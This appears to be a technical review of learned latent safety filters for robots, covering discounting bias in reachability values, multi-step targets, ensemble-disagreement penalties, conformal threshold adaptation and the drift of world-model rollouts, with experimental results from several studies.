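In the simulated block task, the safety value turned negative 14 steps before the red blocks had fallen. If the margin is 1 in safe states and −1 in failure, a state 14 steps from failure has a value of 0.79 at γ = 0.85 and −0.74 at γ = 0.99. A filter with the smaller γ would let the arm continue until about four steps before the fall, when it would be too late for any action to prevent it.

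The limits in seconds also depend on the length of a time step. At 50 steps a second, a common rate for walking robots, 69 steps last only 1.4 seconds. A positive filter threshold helps a little by extending the limits. With the threshold of 0.3 from the real-arm experiments, the filter blocks any action leading to a doomed state until γⁿ falls below 0.35, which makes each limit about 50% longer.

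Discounting also makes the sign of the value depend on the size of the margins. If the classifier scores a failure as −0.2 instead of −1, the value of a doomed state is 1 − 1.2γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, this is positive when the failure is more than 18 steps away, whereas the threshold for a score of −1 is 69 steps. A weak score for a serious failure can therefore remove most of the warning time, and the tanh function that Nakamura and colleagues apply doesn't strengthen weak failure scores.

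Discounting helps when the model predicts failures that wouldn't happen. At γ = 0.85, a false failure ten steps ahead leaves the present value at 0.61, so the robot can continue. If the failure is real and the model predicts an escape, lowering γ doesn't correct the mistaken "safe" classification. It brings the learned value closer to the correct discounted value, but only because it moves the correct value towards "safe". In the earlier example of a car at the edge of a rectangle, the margin was 0.3 and the model predicted an escape to a state with a value of 0.6. The discounted backup gives 0.3 for any γ, although the car is about to crash.

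A smaller γ would therefore suit a filter that interrupts harmless actions too often, but it is a poor way to reduce missed failures, which are more dangerous.

### Why the bias reverses when there is a target

When the robot also has to reach a target, the discounted backup of Hsu and colleagues instead counts an episode as a failure if it is interrupted before the robot arrives. The resulting values are therefore cautious when the future is unknown.

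Suppose a car is safe throughout, with a safety margin of 1, and can reach its parking bay in n steps. The target margin is −1 outside the bay and 1 inside. A car in the bay has a reach-avoid value of 1. One step away, the value is −(1 − γ) + γ = 2γ − 1, and n steps away it is

V = 2γⁿ − 1

This is the previous result with the sign reversed. At γ = 0.85, the value is negative if the bay is more than four steps away, even when the car's path to it is clear. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 69 steps.

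Hsu and colleagues prove a general version. For any γ below 1, every state whose discounted value indicates success belongs to the true reach-avoid set. Raising γ can only add states, and under mild conditions the set approaches the true one as γ approaches 1. In their example, a particle must reach a box without touching obstacles. When they learned the value on a grid, the successful region began close to the target and expanded as they raised γ.

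The case for discounting is therefore stronger for reach-avoid values. At γ = 0.85, an imagined arrival ten steps ahead gives a value of −0.61, so a mistake at that distance can't make the present state count as a success. But the filter also rejects real targets at that distance. An imagined arrival one step ahead still gives a value of 0.7, so discounting doesn't prevent a false success when the model wrongly places the car inside the bay on the next step.

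The guarantee also applies only to the exact discounted value, not to a neural network's estimate of it. Hsu and colleagues compared their networks' predictions with simulated runs of the learned policies. The rate of false successes, meaning predicted successes that turned out to be failures, was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. All the experiments used the true simulated dynamics, so a learned world model would add its own errors.

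To fix this, they stopped relying on the network's value and used the network only to choose actions. They then simulated the resulting run and counted a state as successful only if that run succeeded. For the cars, this reduced the false-success rate to zero by construction, provided the simulator is accurate. If a world model replaced the simulator, the check would be an imagined rollout, and drift could make a run that would actually fail look successful.

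### Discount factors in practice

Published latent safety filters discount very little. Nakamura and colleagues use γ = 0.9999 for their simulated car and both robot arms. Seo and colleagues use the same value for their car, but for the arms they raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training.

Learning is easier at the start if γ begins small and rises gradually. Halving the largest difference between two estimates takes at most five full updates at γ = 0.85 but may take 6,931 at 0.9999. With the smaller γ, the critic can quickly replace its random initial values with estimates based on nearby margins. Raising γ then extends the horizon from a fraction of a second to several minutes.

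Once γ has reached 0.9999, however, training moves the critic towards the value for that setting, and the earlier, stronger discount no longer limits distant errors. In Seo and colleagues' simulated block-plucking experiments, the average trial lasted about 50 to 185 steps, depending on the controller and difficulty. At γ = 0.9999, an event 185 steps away still keeps 98% of its weight. This final setting mainly makes the backup converge while changing few verdicts, and it provides almost no protection from model error.

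One of the car experiments shows how large the remaining error can be. The recordings contained 1,000 expert drives that never entered the unsafe set and only 50 random ones, so the world model had little data near the obstacle. A standard latent safety filter trained with γ = 0.9999 classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe. The bias from discounting is tiny at this γ over the short distances in the arena, so it can't explain that result.

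A middle value of γ might be a better compromise. With margins of 1 and −1, a doomed state n steps from failure gets a negative value only if γ is greater than 2^(−1/n). This threshold is 0.955 for the 15 steps between the point of no return and the crash in the car example, and 0.996 for 180 steps. At γ = 0.96, an error 30 steps ahead keeps 29% of its weight, and the fixed-point bound in the earlier numerical example falls from about 100 to 0.24.

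But at γ = 0.96, the doomed state 15 steps from the crash has a value of only −0.08, so a small error in the critic could make it positive. The designer also has to know the longest possible delay before a failure, as with a finite-horizon value. This is easy to calculate in a two-metre arena, but much harder for a robot that might leave a pan on a hotplate.

### Learning from several steps at once

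λ-Reachability, the method of Chen and colleagues, makes the backup converge in another way. Its targets take margins from a longer stretch of a rollout instead of a single step, so the critic's estimate matters less. With positive meaning safe, their target is

y = min{ l(zₜ), l(zₜ₊₁), …, l(zₜ₊ₙ₋₁), b }

The program draws the number of steps, n, at random. After each step, the stretch continues with probability λ, so its average length is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99. The last term, b, is the critic's estimate for the state after the stretch, but the program includes it only with probability δⁿ. Otherwise it sets b to a number so high that it doesn't affect the minimum.

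If λ = 0, every stretch is one step long, and the average target is the ordinary discounted backup with γ = δ. Longer stretches make the updates converge faster. Each full update multiplies the largest difference between two estimates by at most δ(1 − λ)/(1 − λδ), which is just under 0.5 when λ and δ are both 0.99. For an ordinary backup with γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.99.

The horizon also grows. In the doomed-state example, with λ and δ both at 0.99, the value n steps before failure is 1 − 2 × 0.99ⁿ(1 + 0.01n), provided the rollouts are long enough. It turns positive when failure is more than about 166 steps away, compared with 69 for the ordinary backup. The value is still biased towards judging states safe, but Chen and colleagues prove that this bias disappears as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays below 1.

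They tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid with a fixed walking policy. The critic predicted whether the robot would fall or, in another task, be hit by a ball. They trained it on simulated rollouts, then tested it on new simulated runs and on a real robot, which they pushed or threw balls at. The baseline used one-step discounted targets and raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99. The table gives the share of states leading to failure that each critic wrongly judged safe.

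| Training target | Balance, simulated | Balls, simulated | Balance, real | Balls, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 0.2% | 6.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.4% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 31.8% |
| λ = 0.5 | 31.9% | 48.0% | 18.8% | 48.4% |
| λ = 0 | 47.4% | 59.6% | 31.8% | 54.0% |
| One-step baseline | 49.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% | 72.2% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the baseline's errors mainly to slow learning, because a one-step target carries information about a failure back only one step per update. Their training settings support this explanation. In the simulated tests, training lasted 2,000 updates, and the copy of the critic that supplied the targets moved 5% of the way towards the current critic every ten updates. At that rate, information about a failure travels back only about ten steps by the end of training. Longer training might have reduced the baseline's disadvantage.

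The real-robot comparison with the baseline is harder to interpret because, in those tests, λ-Reachability also used two critics and extra loss terms, including one that directly trained the sign of the value, while the baseline had neither. Comparing different values of λ is more informative, and the longer stretches still did much better when the robot had to avoid balls.

On the real balance task, λ = 0.5, whose stretches average two steps, gave the earliest warnings. They covered 84% of the possible warning time, compared with 81% for λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that long stretches train the critic to rely on predictable futures, which noisy real sensors don't provide. World-model drift could favour short stretches for a similar reason, but a difference of three percentage points is weak evidence when the results vary by up to 12 points around their averages.

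If a world model replaced the simulator, the margins in each target would come from imagined states, and those late in a stretch could be wrong because of drift. One-step targets wouldn't avoid this, since they pass the same model's errors back through a chain of backups. With a perfect critic, both methods approach the safety value under the model's dynamics as their discounting bias disappears. Multi-step targets would help the critic learn that value faster and with fewer bootstrapping errors, but they wouldn't make it more accurate for the real robot.

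Shortening the imagined rollout might not lose much of this advantage. When Chen and colleagues limited the stretches to 50 steps instead of 200, the share of missed failures in the simulated ball task rose only from 6.2% to 7.5%. Latent safety filters use even lower caps of 16 to 30 steps, so the critic would have to estimate more of the future.

A further difficulty is that the filter must find the best action. λ-Reachability evaluates one fixed policy, whereas a latent safety filter improves its policy during training and stores old rollouts. Suppose an earlier policy drove the imagined car into the obstacle on the fifth step. A multi-step target from that rollout would give the starting state a negative value even if the current policy could steer clear. A one-step target uses the best next action instead. New rollouts from the current policy would reduce this problem and take little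 compute to produce in imagination, but random exploration could still cause crashes that a better action would avoid.

The critic's initial values matter too. If γ is close to 1 and the critic initially rates every state unsafe, the minimum in each backup tends to preserve those low values. Chen and colleagues therefore start with a critic that rates every state safe, and let failures in the rollouts lower its estimates. With a world model, a dangerous state would stay marked safe if the imagined rollouts failed to show its danger.

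### Discounting without changing the sign

El-Hajj and colleagues remove the bias by discounting the future margins themselves, without averaging them with the present one. They develop the method for reaching a target and explain that the same argument works for avoiding failure. With discrete steps and positive meaning safe, the avoidance version is

V(z) = min{ l(z), γ maxₐ V(z′) }

For a fixed sequence of states, the discounted value is the minimum of l(z₀), γl(z₁), γ²l(z₂) and so on. Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so a failure contributes a negative term however distant it is. In the doomed-state example, the value is −γⁿ, which is negative for every n. The factor γ also makes repeated updates converge to a single answer.

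El-Hajj and colleagues thus obtain both convergence and the exact reachable set. In their numerical tests, the zero boundary of the learned value closely matched that of the classical Hamilton-Jacobi solution. They calculated the training targets from known dynamics, so these tests don't show how the method behaves with an inaccurate model.

A filter using this value would need a threshold slightly below zero. If the robot can stay safe forever, the discounted margins shrink towards zero, so the infinite-horizon value is exactly zero. A filter that required a value above 0.3, as on the real arm, would reject every action. The lower threshold would again allow some distant failures. With γ = 0.85 and a threshold of −0.01, an action would pass if the unavoidable failure was more than 28 steps away.

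The operator puts the boundary in the right place but doesn't make a distant failure easier for the critic to detect. At γ = 0.85, a failure 30 steps away has a value of −0.008, compared with zero for a state that is safe forever. A neural network's error could easily be larger than that difference.

The method doesn't correct model error either. If an imagined rollout escapes a failure that is actually unavoidable, the doomed state gets a value of zero, the same as a safe state. The fixed-point bound is also unchanged, because γ still multiplies the error in the next state's value. In the earlier numerical example, that bound was 0.06 at γ = 0.85, which exceeds the magnitude of the value of any failure more than 17 steps away. The new backup would let a designer choose a smaller γ without building in a wrong sign, but the sign would stay correct only if the world model and critic were very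 accurate.

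## The case for measuring model error and acting on it

Some error will remain after any amount of training. Short rollouts and discounting limit its effect, but they don't show which predictions are wrong. A filter that could estimate the error of each prediction would need to be cautious only where that error is large.

Researchers have proposed two ways to estimate a world model's error. The first is to train several predictors on the same recordings and treat disagreement among them as a sign that they lack data. This ensemble disagreement can be computed during imagined rollouts, before the robot acts. The second is to compare each prediction with the next real observation, which measures the error directly but only after the robot has acted.

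The choice between relying on disagreement among predictors and waiting for an observation depends mainly on whether predictors trained on the same data make the same mistakes. If they do, disagreement stays low even when the predictions are wrong, and the filter gets no warning. Predictors that make different mistakes can reveal a danger through their disagreement before the robot approaches it, so waiting for an observation loses time.

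### Treating disagreement as failure

Seo and colleagues add an ensemble of five or ten small networks to a trained world model. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next latent from the current latent and action. Their disagreement, u, is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the mixture of these distributions minus their average entropy. If every network predicts the same broad distribution, u is zero, so randomness that all the networks expect doesn't count as disagreement. The margin of an imagined state becomes min{ l(z), κ(τ − u) }, where τ is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. When the disagreement about a transition exceeds τ, the margin is negative, as if the robot had crashed. The safety backup carries this negative value to earlier states, so the safety policy learns to avoid poorly understood transitions as well as known failures.

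The program has to assess the transition as well as the resulting state, because an impossible jump can end in a plausible state. The imagined car, for example, landed in an ordinary state when it jumped out of the rectangle. Seo and colleagues compared the two kinds of check on a car task in which no recording entered the failure zone. The filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe when the detector scored only how familiar the predicted latent was, compared with 5% when it used ensemble disagreement. *MEND* (2026) describes another detector that scores predicted latents, then moves suspicious image patches towards latents that resemble real ones. It could also miss an impossible jump that ends in a plausible state.

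To set τ, Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a threshold on held-out data. For each of 500 held-out drives, they find the level of disagreement that only 5% of its steps exceed. They then choose τ so that about 95% of these levels fall below it. This limits false alarms on drives like the recorded ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch bad predictions, because the calibration data contain no examples of them. In the same car task, raising τ by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states judged safe from 5% to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 cut that share to 3%, but also reduced the share of safe states judged safe from 93% to 85%.

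### Results with sparse recordings of danger

The method helped most when the recordings contained little unsafe driving. In the car experiment with only 50 random drives, the disagreement penalty reduced the share of unsafe states judged safe from 30% to 5%. When Seo and colleagues ran the safety policies from 181 difficult starts, where the car was still safe but faced the obstacle, the penalty raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 82%. Over all of the roughly 10,000 safe starts, the share was 97% with the penalty and 98% without it, so the benefit was confined to the difficult starts.

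The penalty's advantage disappeared with more data. With ten random drives, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states was 79% for the standard filter and 93% for the one with the penalty. With 500, it was 97% for both.

The car experiment also used the car's true position, which a real robot would lack. The region outside the arena was safe but absent from the recordings, so the penalty would have marked it as a failure. Seo and colleagues used the true position to switch off the penalty there. Without such information, a filter can't tell whether an unfamiliar place is harmless or dangerous.

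In the simulated block-plucking task, Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starts with two task policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other a diffusion policy trained to imitate recorded demonstrations.

| Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Standard | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | With disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
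| Imitation | Standard | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | With disagreement | 57% | 15% | 28% |

Failures fell in both cases, but the arm ran out of time more often. With the first policy, the filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the standard filter. Stopping too often is safer than toppling the blocks, but some of the reduction in failures came from tasks the arm never finished.

The largest improvement was on a real robot arm playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had originally toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the standard filter and 8% with the disagreement penalty. These replays show that the filter can interrupt dangerous actions, but they don't measure how often it would interrupt useful ones.

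### When disagreement falls but error grows

Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement about a single prediction reflects the drift that builds up over many, using the Dreamer-type models from their reward experiment. The four tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah run, a one-legged hopper hop and a two-legged walker run. For each task, they trained five models with a Gaussian latent state and five whose random part consisted of discrete categories. Each model trained on one million simulated steps and had an ensemble of five next-latent predictors.

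For each trained model, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each state, for a total of 500 rollouts per task for each model design and type of starting state. A decoder recovered the body's position from the imagined latents, and the error was the average distance between this position and the simulator's position after the same actions.

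The error grew along the imagined rollouts from both kinds of start, but disagreement didn't. It stayed low from familiar starts, while from unfamiliar ones it began high and soon fell to the same low level, even as the imagined body moved further from the real one. The error grew because the models no longer received camera images. When they made one-step predictions from latents that included new observations, they stayed accurate from familiar starts, and their initially large errors from unfamiliar starts shrank.

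Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, the same pull towards familiar latent regions that they suggest inflated the imagined rewards. Suppose a real car has slid to the edge of the arena, but its imagined copy has drifted to the middle, where there is plenty of recorded data. All five predictors are accurate for a car in the middle, so they agree on the next step, even though it is wrong for the real car. By contrast, when an ensemble was trained on physical coordinates for a similar running task, its rollouts from unfamiliar starts became unstable and its disagreement stayed high.

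The evidence for the attractor comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and Berger and colleagues describe the attractor as an observation, not a definitive finding. The selection of starts may also exaggerate the fall in disagreement, because states chosen for an extreme value usually lead to less extreme ones. But this selection effect doesn't explain the results from familiar starts, where disagreement stayed flat while the error grew.

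Low disagreement at step 40 of a rollout is therefore no evidence that the first 39 predictions were right. How much this matters to a safety filter depends on how the rollout went wrong. If the imagined car jumps out of an obstacle in a single step, one disagreement reading above τ is enough, because that step gets a negative margin and the minimum over the rollout stays negative however familiar the later states are.

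Gradual drift can escape detection. Suppose a transition exceeds τ only when its one-step error is at least 0.05, and each prediction is wrong by 0.01 in the same direction. After 25 steps the drift is 0.25, but no transition has exceeded τ. An imagination cap of 20 or 30 steps limits the drift, so disagreement works better with short rollouts than as a substitute for them. At run time, the filter checks disagreement just one step beyond a real observation, where Berger and colleagues consider it informative.

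### Evidence from other world models

The attractor effect may not occur in every kind of world model. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five predictors that used the same frozen DINOv2 encoder on a running task. Their predictions showed some signs of moving towards the training data, but not the full pattern that Vakalis had defined in advance.

Vakalis also measured how well disagreement ranked predictions from least to most wrong, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The score was 0.678 when the actions came from a trained policy and 0.027 when they were random. Disagreement also ranked errors usefully in two other model families, scoring 0.776 for TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for LeWorldModel. The study looked only five steps ahead, so it shows that disagreement can be informative over short rollouts. The results are less reassuring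 about unusual actions, which a safety policy may need in an emergency.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested DINO-WM on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors and measured error as the distance between the block's predicted and true positions. Disagreement among the predictors kept rising over 50 imagined steps, without the fall that Berger and colleagues saw. Error also grew with time, but at any given step disagreement was a poor guide to which rollouts had the largest errors. Its score for ranking them fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by step 15.

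They then changed the physics while the models predicted one step at a time from real images, so drift could not affect the results. On a slippery floor, where the block kept sliding after a push, prediction error rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but disagreement between the models fell by 23%. A disagreement alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

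Khan and Šiljak traced this to the predictors having learned to ignore the block's earlier motion. The predictors receive three frames, which are enough to work out how the block is moving. Replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one hardly changed the error, even when the block was sliding. The training data contained only one level of friction, and the block moved only when pushed, so its earlier motion added almost no information beyond the current frame and action. All three predictors learned the same law of motion, so nothing made their predictions differ when it stopped applying. More predictors trained on the same data would probably share this fault.

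The three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published DINO-WM model, and the study covered a single task. However, the published model also didn't account for the block's motion. The one-step error in latent space roughly doubled on the slippery floor, so measuring it gave a warning that disagreement among the predictors didn't.

### Adjusting the threshold from the value's errors

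Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use real observations to adjust the filter's threshold. Their method is called ACoFi. Before an action, the critic gives its safety value, Q(z, a). Once the next image arrives, the filter computes a new estimate, R, from the safety backup at the latent that the encoder infers from it. The shortfall is

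S = max{0, Q(z, a) − R}

If the critic predicted 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.2, the shortfall is 0.3. A result better than predicted counts as zero, since only overestimates are dangerous. The filter keeps a list of past shortfalls and picks a level, q, that most of them don't exceed. It allows the next task action only if

Q(z, a) ≥ q + γc + (1 − γ) l(z)

where c is the ordinary fixed threshold. When γ is close to 1, the requirement is approximately c + q. With c = 0.1 and q = 0.3, an action needs a safety value of about 0.4 instead of 0.1.

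The level q changes according to adaptive conformal inference, a method for data whose behaviour may shift over time. The designer chooses a target miss rate α, and a miss is a step whose shortfall exceeds q. The filter sets q so that a fraction αₜ of the past shortfalls lies above it, and updates this fraction after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Huriot and colleagues use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 for the car. A miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to raise q, and a step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01. The two changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

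With these settings, this rule guarantees that the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most 17/T, whatever the data look like. After 1,000 steps, the rate is within 1.7 percentage points of α = 20%. After 100 steps, or about seven seconds at 15 steps a second, it could still be as high as 37%. The guarantee covers errors in the learned value, not crashes.

Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold on a simulated car trained at constant speed. In the hardest test, random changes of up to 100% affected both speed and steering at every step. The learned value fell below the threshold on an average of 2.4 steps per run with ACoFi and 3.4 with the fixed threshold, in runs of about 600 steps. In a second environment, CarGoal, where the car had to reach goals without hitting fixed or movable obstacles, ACoFi reduced unsafe steps from 140 to 36 per 1,000. The car reached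 about 1.2 goals per run with either filter, far fewer than the 5.9 it reached with the unfiltered task policy.

In both experiments, a step counted as unsafe when the learned value was too low, not when the car hit something. If the critic overestimated the safety of some region, dangerous steps there would have counted as safe. The results show that ACoFi kept the car where the critic gave higher values, which is weaker evidence of safety than a lower collision rate would be.

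The shortfall has a similar weakness because it compares two of the critic's own estimates. This warning sign stayed at zero for several steps in the earlier slippery-patch test.

### Searching around the prediction

Cao and Bansal avoid this problem by recording the one-step error in latent space, before the critic is involved. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recorded errors into a radius q. The filter then predicts the result of the next task action and searches all latents within that radius for the one with the lowest safety value:

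V_low(ẑₜ₊₁) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ q

If the predicted latent has a value of 0.3 but another latent within the radius has a value of −0.1, the safety policy takes over. Gradient descent approximates the lowest value within the radius, stepping towards lower values and returning to the edge whenever a step goes outside it.

For a single step, if the prediction error is no larger than q, the real next latent lies inside the ball, so its learned value can't be below V_low. The search lowers the value by at most L_V·q, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of the learned value, so when the model is accurate and q is small, the filter behaves almost as before. Mootz and colleagues cite a related result that latent barrier functions, another kind of safety filter, keep the real system safe if their margin from the unsafe set is proportional to the error of the latent dynamics.

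A large ball may include latents that represent no possible situation, and their low values could stop the robot unnecessarily. Cao and Bansal therefore cap q at a maximum based on held-out trajectories, and the filter starts each run at that maximum because it has not yet recorded any errors. They prove that, for their hardware settings, the real error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of steps, with probability at least 75%. This is a loose guarantee for a safety system, since all the misses could occur just before a failure. The bound also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene.

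### The slippery car, the vase and the tomato

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with three others: the standard latent safety filter, the disagreement filter of Seo and colleagues, and ACoFi. In the slippery-patch test, the car hit the obstacle with all three. Ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the patch than outside. No recording showed the car moving at the higher speed, so the predictors all predicted the normal speed. With Cao and Bansal's filter, the observed error rose sharply when the car entered the patch, so the radius grew, the lowest value in the ball dropped, and the safety policy turned the car away in time. This single illustration doesn't establish a failure rate.

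Cao and Bansal ran a broader test with a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Its world model had learned from 1,714 safe and 1,286 failed recordings. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. They then introduced errors by changing the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or by delaying the camera images by up to four steps. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the standard filter and ACoFi.

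The disagreement filter had the lowest failure rate under these conditions, but it often prevented the arm from finishing. It kept classifying states as unfamiliar, so the safety policy repeatedly took over until the arm stalled. Seo and colleagues' own block task also had a higher rate of incomplete trials. Cao and Bansal saw more incomplete trials with their filter too, and they attribute the increase to a task policy that had never learned to resume after an interruption.

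In the hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a trial failed if the tomato landed outside. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successful throws it left intact.

All four filters prevented many failures when the throws resembled the training data. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the disagreement filter and Cao and Bansal's filter still did well, but the standard filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. The jerk was an unusual action, so the predictors' estimates of its result could differ before the robot carried it out.

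In the third condition, the camera images were delayed by ten steps, or about two-thirds of a second. The best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's. Each old image looked normal, so it would cause little disagreement within the ensemble, but the images no longer matched the arm's movements. The observed error stayed high and rose as the dustpan tipped. This error doesn't measure how wrong the model is about the present, because the comparison image is out of date, but it still signals that the predictions and observations don't match.

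The replays kept the robot's proposed actions fixed, so they couldn't reveal the stalling seen in simulation. The search increased the filter's computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which still fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps a second.

### A late correction to a faulty value

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It can measure an error only after the robot has experienced it, which may be too late. The car in the opening example must begin its turn about half a metre from the obstacle's edge. If a slippery patch makes the car 1.5 times as fast but leaves its turning rate unchanged, the radius of its tightest turn grows from 0.8 to 1.2 metres, and it must start turning about 0.7 metres from the edge. If the patch begins one metre from the obstacle, the filter has about four steps to notice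 the error and respond. If it begins 0.6 metres away, the crash is already unavoidable when the first error appears.

The correction also covers only the error in the next latent. On the patch, the car moves 7.5 centimetres per step and the model predicts 5, so the one-step error is 2.5 centimetres. But the point of no return has moved by about 18 centimetres, because the car will keep moving faster than the model predicts at every later step. The value function was learned at normal speed and doesn't include those later errors. A search over positions up to 2.5 centimetres ahead would make the car turn only 2.5 centimetres sooner. The actual search covers every direction in latent space, including changes of heading and impossible states, so it can lower the value by much more. That may be why the correction worked in the test, but it means the size of the correction is partly accidental.

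The search can't help when the learned value is wrong throughout the ball. Suppose the critic has wrongly learned that a car can escape through the purple rectangle, and it gives every nearby latent a value between 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest value in the ball is 0.3, so the filter allows the car to drive in. Even if the filter did intervene, its safety policy would have learned from the same false escape. Correcting such an error requires changing the value function, for example through new recordings or a disagreement penalty during training.

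An observed error also depends on the encoder. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, point out that the encoder, dynamics and decoder can each fail separately, and that later stages amplify an early mistake. If the encoder leaves the temperature of a pan of wax out of the latent state, the predicted and inferred latents can match perfectly while the wax overheats.

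A filter could combine the two kinds of measurement. A disagreement penalty during training could give the purple rectangle a negative value before any car approached it, and a search at run time could respond to the slippery patch. Cao and Bansal compared the two methods but did not test them together. A combined filter would intervene on either measurement, so it could stall more often than a filter that uses only one.

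## How far imagined rollouts drift, and whether it changes the verdict

The case for each of the four responses depends partly on how fast drift grows. A cap on rollout length, typically 16 to 30 steps in published latent safety filters, helps most if the error becomes serious soon after the cap. Multi-step training can remove growth caused by the model, but not by the system it describes. All four responses also assume that drift leads to wrong verdicts. Researchers have measured how drift grows in many models but have rarely measured its effect on verdicts.

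### How researchers measure drift

To measure drift, researchers give a world model the first few steps of a recording and then only the recorded actions. At each later step, they compare the imagined latent with the one the encoder infers from the real observation. The simplest measure is the distance between the two latents, which needs no labels and covers everything in the latent state.

Latent distances can't be compared across models that learn their own latent spaces, because each space has its own scale. For example, Cao and Bansal used one-step errors on held-out recordings to set the largest radius that their filter could search, which was 2.0 for a simulated arm and 4.5 for a real one. Both world models were Dreamer models, but the larger limit doesn't show that the real arm's model predicted less accurately, because each model had its own latent scale and the limits came from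 different percentiles of the error. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between consecutive latents would remove the difference in scale, but errors of the same size could still have different physical meanings. Models that share a frozen encoder can be compared on the same recordings.

A second method is to decode the imagined latent into an image and compare it with the real one. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang did this with a world model of 350 million parameters, trained on recordings of 200 simulated tasks. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is measured in decibels:

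PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak pixel value² / mean squared pixel error)

A 3-decibel rise in PSNR means that the squared error has halved. Each rollout's score is its PSNR minus that of a trivial prediction, which repeats the last real frame at every step. If the score is zero or negative, the imagined video is no more accurate than the repeated frame, and the rollout is classed as divergent.

This measure mixes errors in the dynamics with errors in the encoder and decoder. On ten tasks outside the model's training data, its rollouts scored about 12.5 decibels below the still picture, so their squared error was about 18 times as large. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 trajectories of random actions per task. Retraining only the dynamics on these raised the score to −11.3 decibels, while retraining the encoder and decoder as well raised it to +2.7. Most of the apparent drift on these tasks therefore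 came from the encoder and decoder.

Pixel error also gives large objects more weight than small ones. A slight error in the position of the robot's arm changes more pixels than a sweet falling out of a bag.

A third method uses a probe, a small network that learns to recover a physical quantity, such as position, from a latent. Position error can then be measured in metres and compared across models. Berger and colleagues used a decoder in this way for their 50-step rollouts. However, the probe adds its own errors, and with SkyJEPA's latents, for example, the position error depended heavily on the decoder. A probe also learns from latents of real observations, so its output for a badly drifted latent may be meaningless.

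Some studies avoid these problems by training a model to predict the physical state directly. This isolates errors in the learned dynamics, but it misses any errors an encoder would make in summarising the images.

### Exponential, linear and flat error curves

Lambert and colleagues found in 2022 that the size and shape of the error curve depend most on the system being predicted. Besides their linear systems, they simulated a pole balanced on a cart, a robot arm and a quadrotor. On each they compared several kinds of neural network, some predicting a single next state and others a probability distribution, and no kind was consistently the most accurate. Random disturbances also had a large effect. In the linear systems, raising the noise from 10 to 15 times its normal level made the error 15 times as large.

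An error growth rate measured on one robot is a poor guide to another. A pan of wax heats slowly and predictably, whereas a walking robot that has started to fall deviates from its normal motion faster at every step.

The choice of model still matters. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four designs on the same simulated tasks. Each model received ten steps of the true state and then predicted the next 90 without further observations. The first design was the recurrent state-space model from Dreamer, which many latent safety filters use, and the second was a transformer. The third, MoSim, is a neural ordinary differential equation, which learns how fast each quantity changes and adds up the changes. The fourth, Diffusion Forcing, starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a prediction. The table gives the mean squared error over the 90 steps. The units differ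 between tasks, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Spinning body | Rolling body | Circular motion | Rotating body | Atari Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state-space model | 341.6 | 0.026 | 0.823 | 0.084 | 1,095 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.014 | 0.978 | 0.023 | 546 |
| MoSim | 0.632 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 | 0.0000001 | 2,684 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 2.32 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 333 |

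MoSim's error grew exponentially with rollout length, while the other three models' error grew much less. But MoSim started from a very small error, so it still had the lowest average error on three of the four physics tasks. The recurrent state-space model's error grew more slowly than MoSim's, but it was the highest on three of the four tasks.

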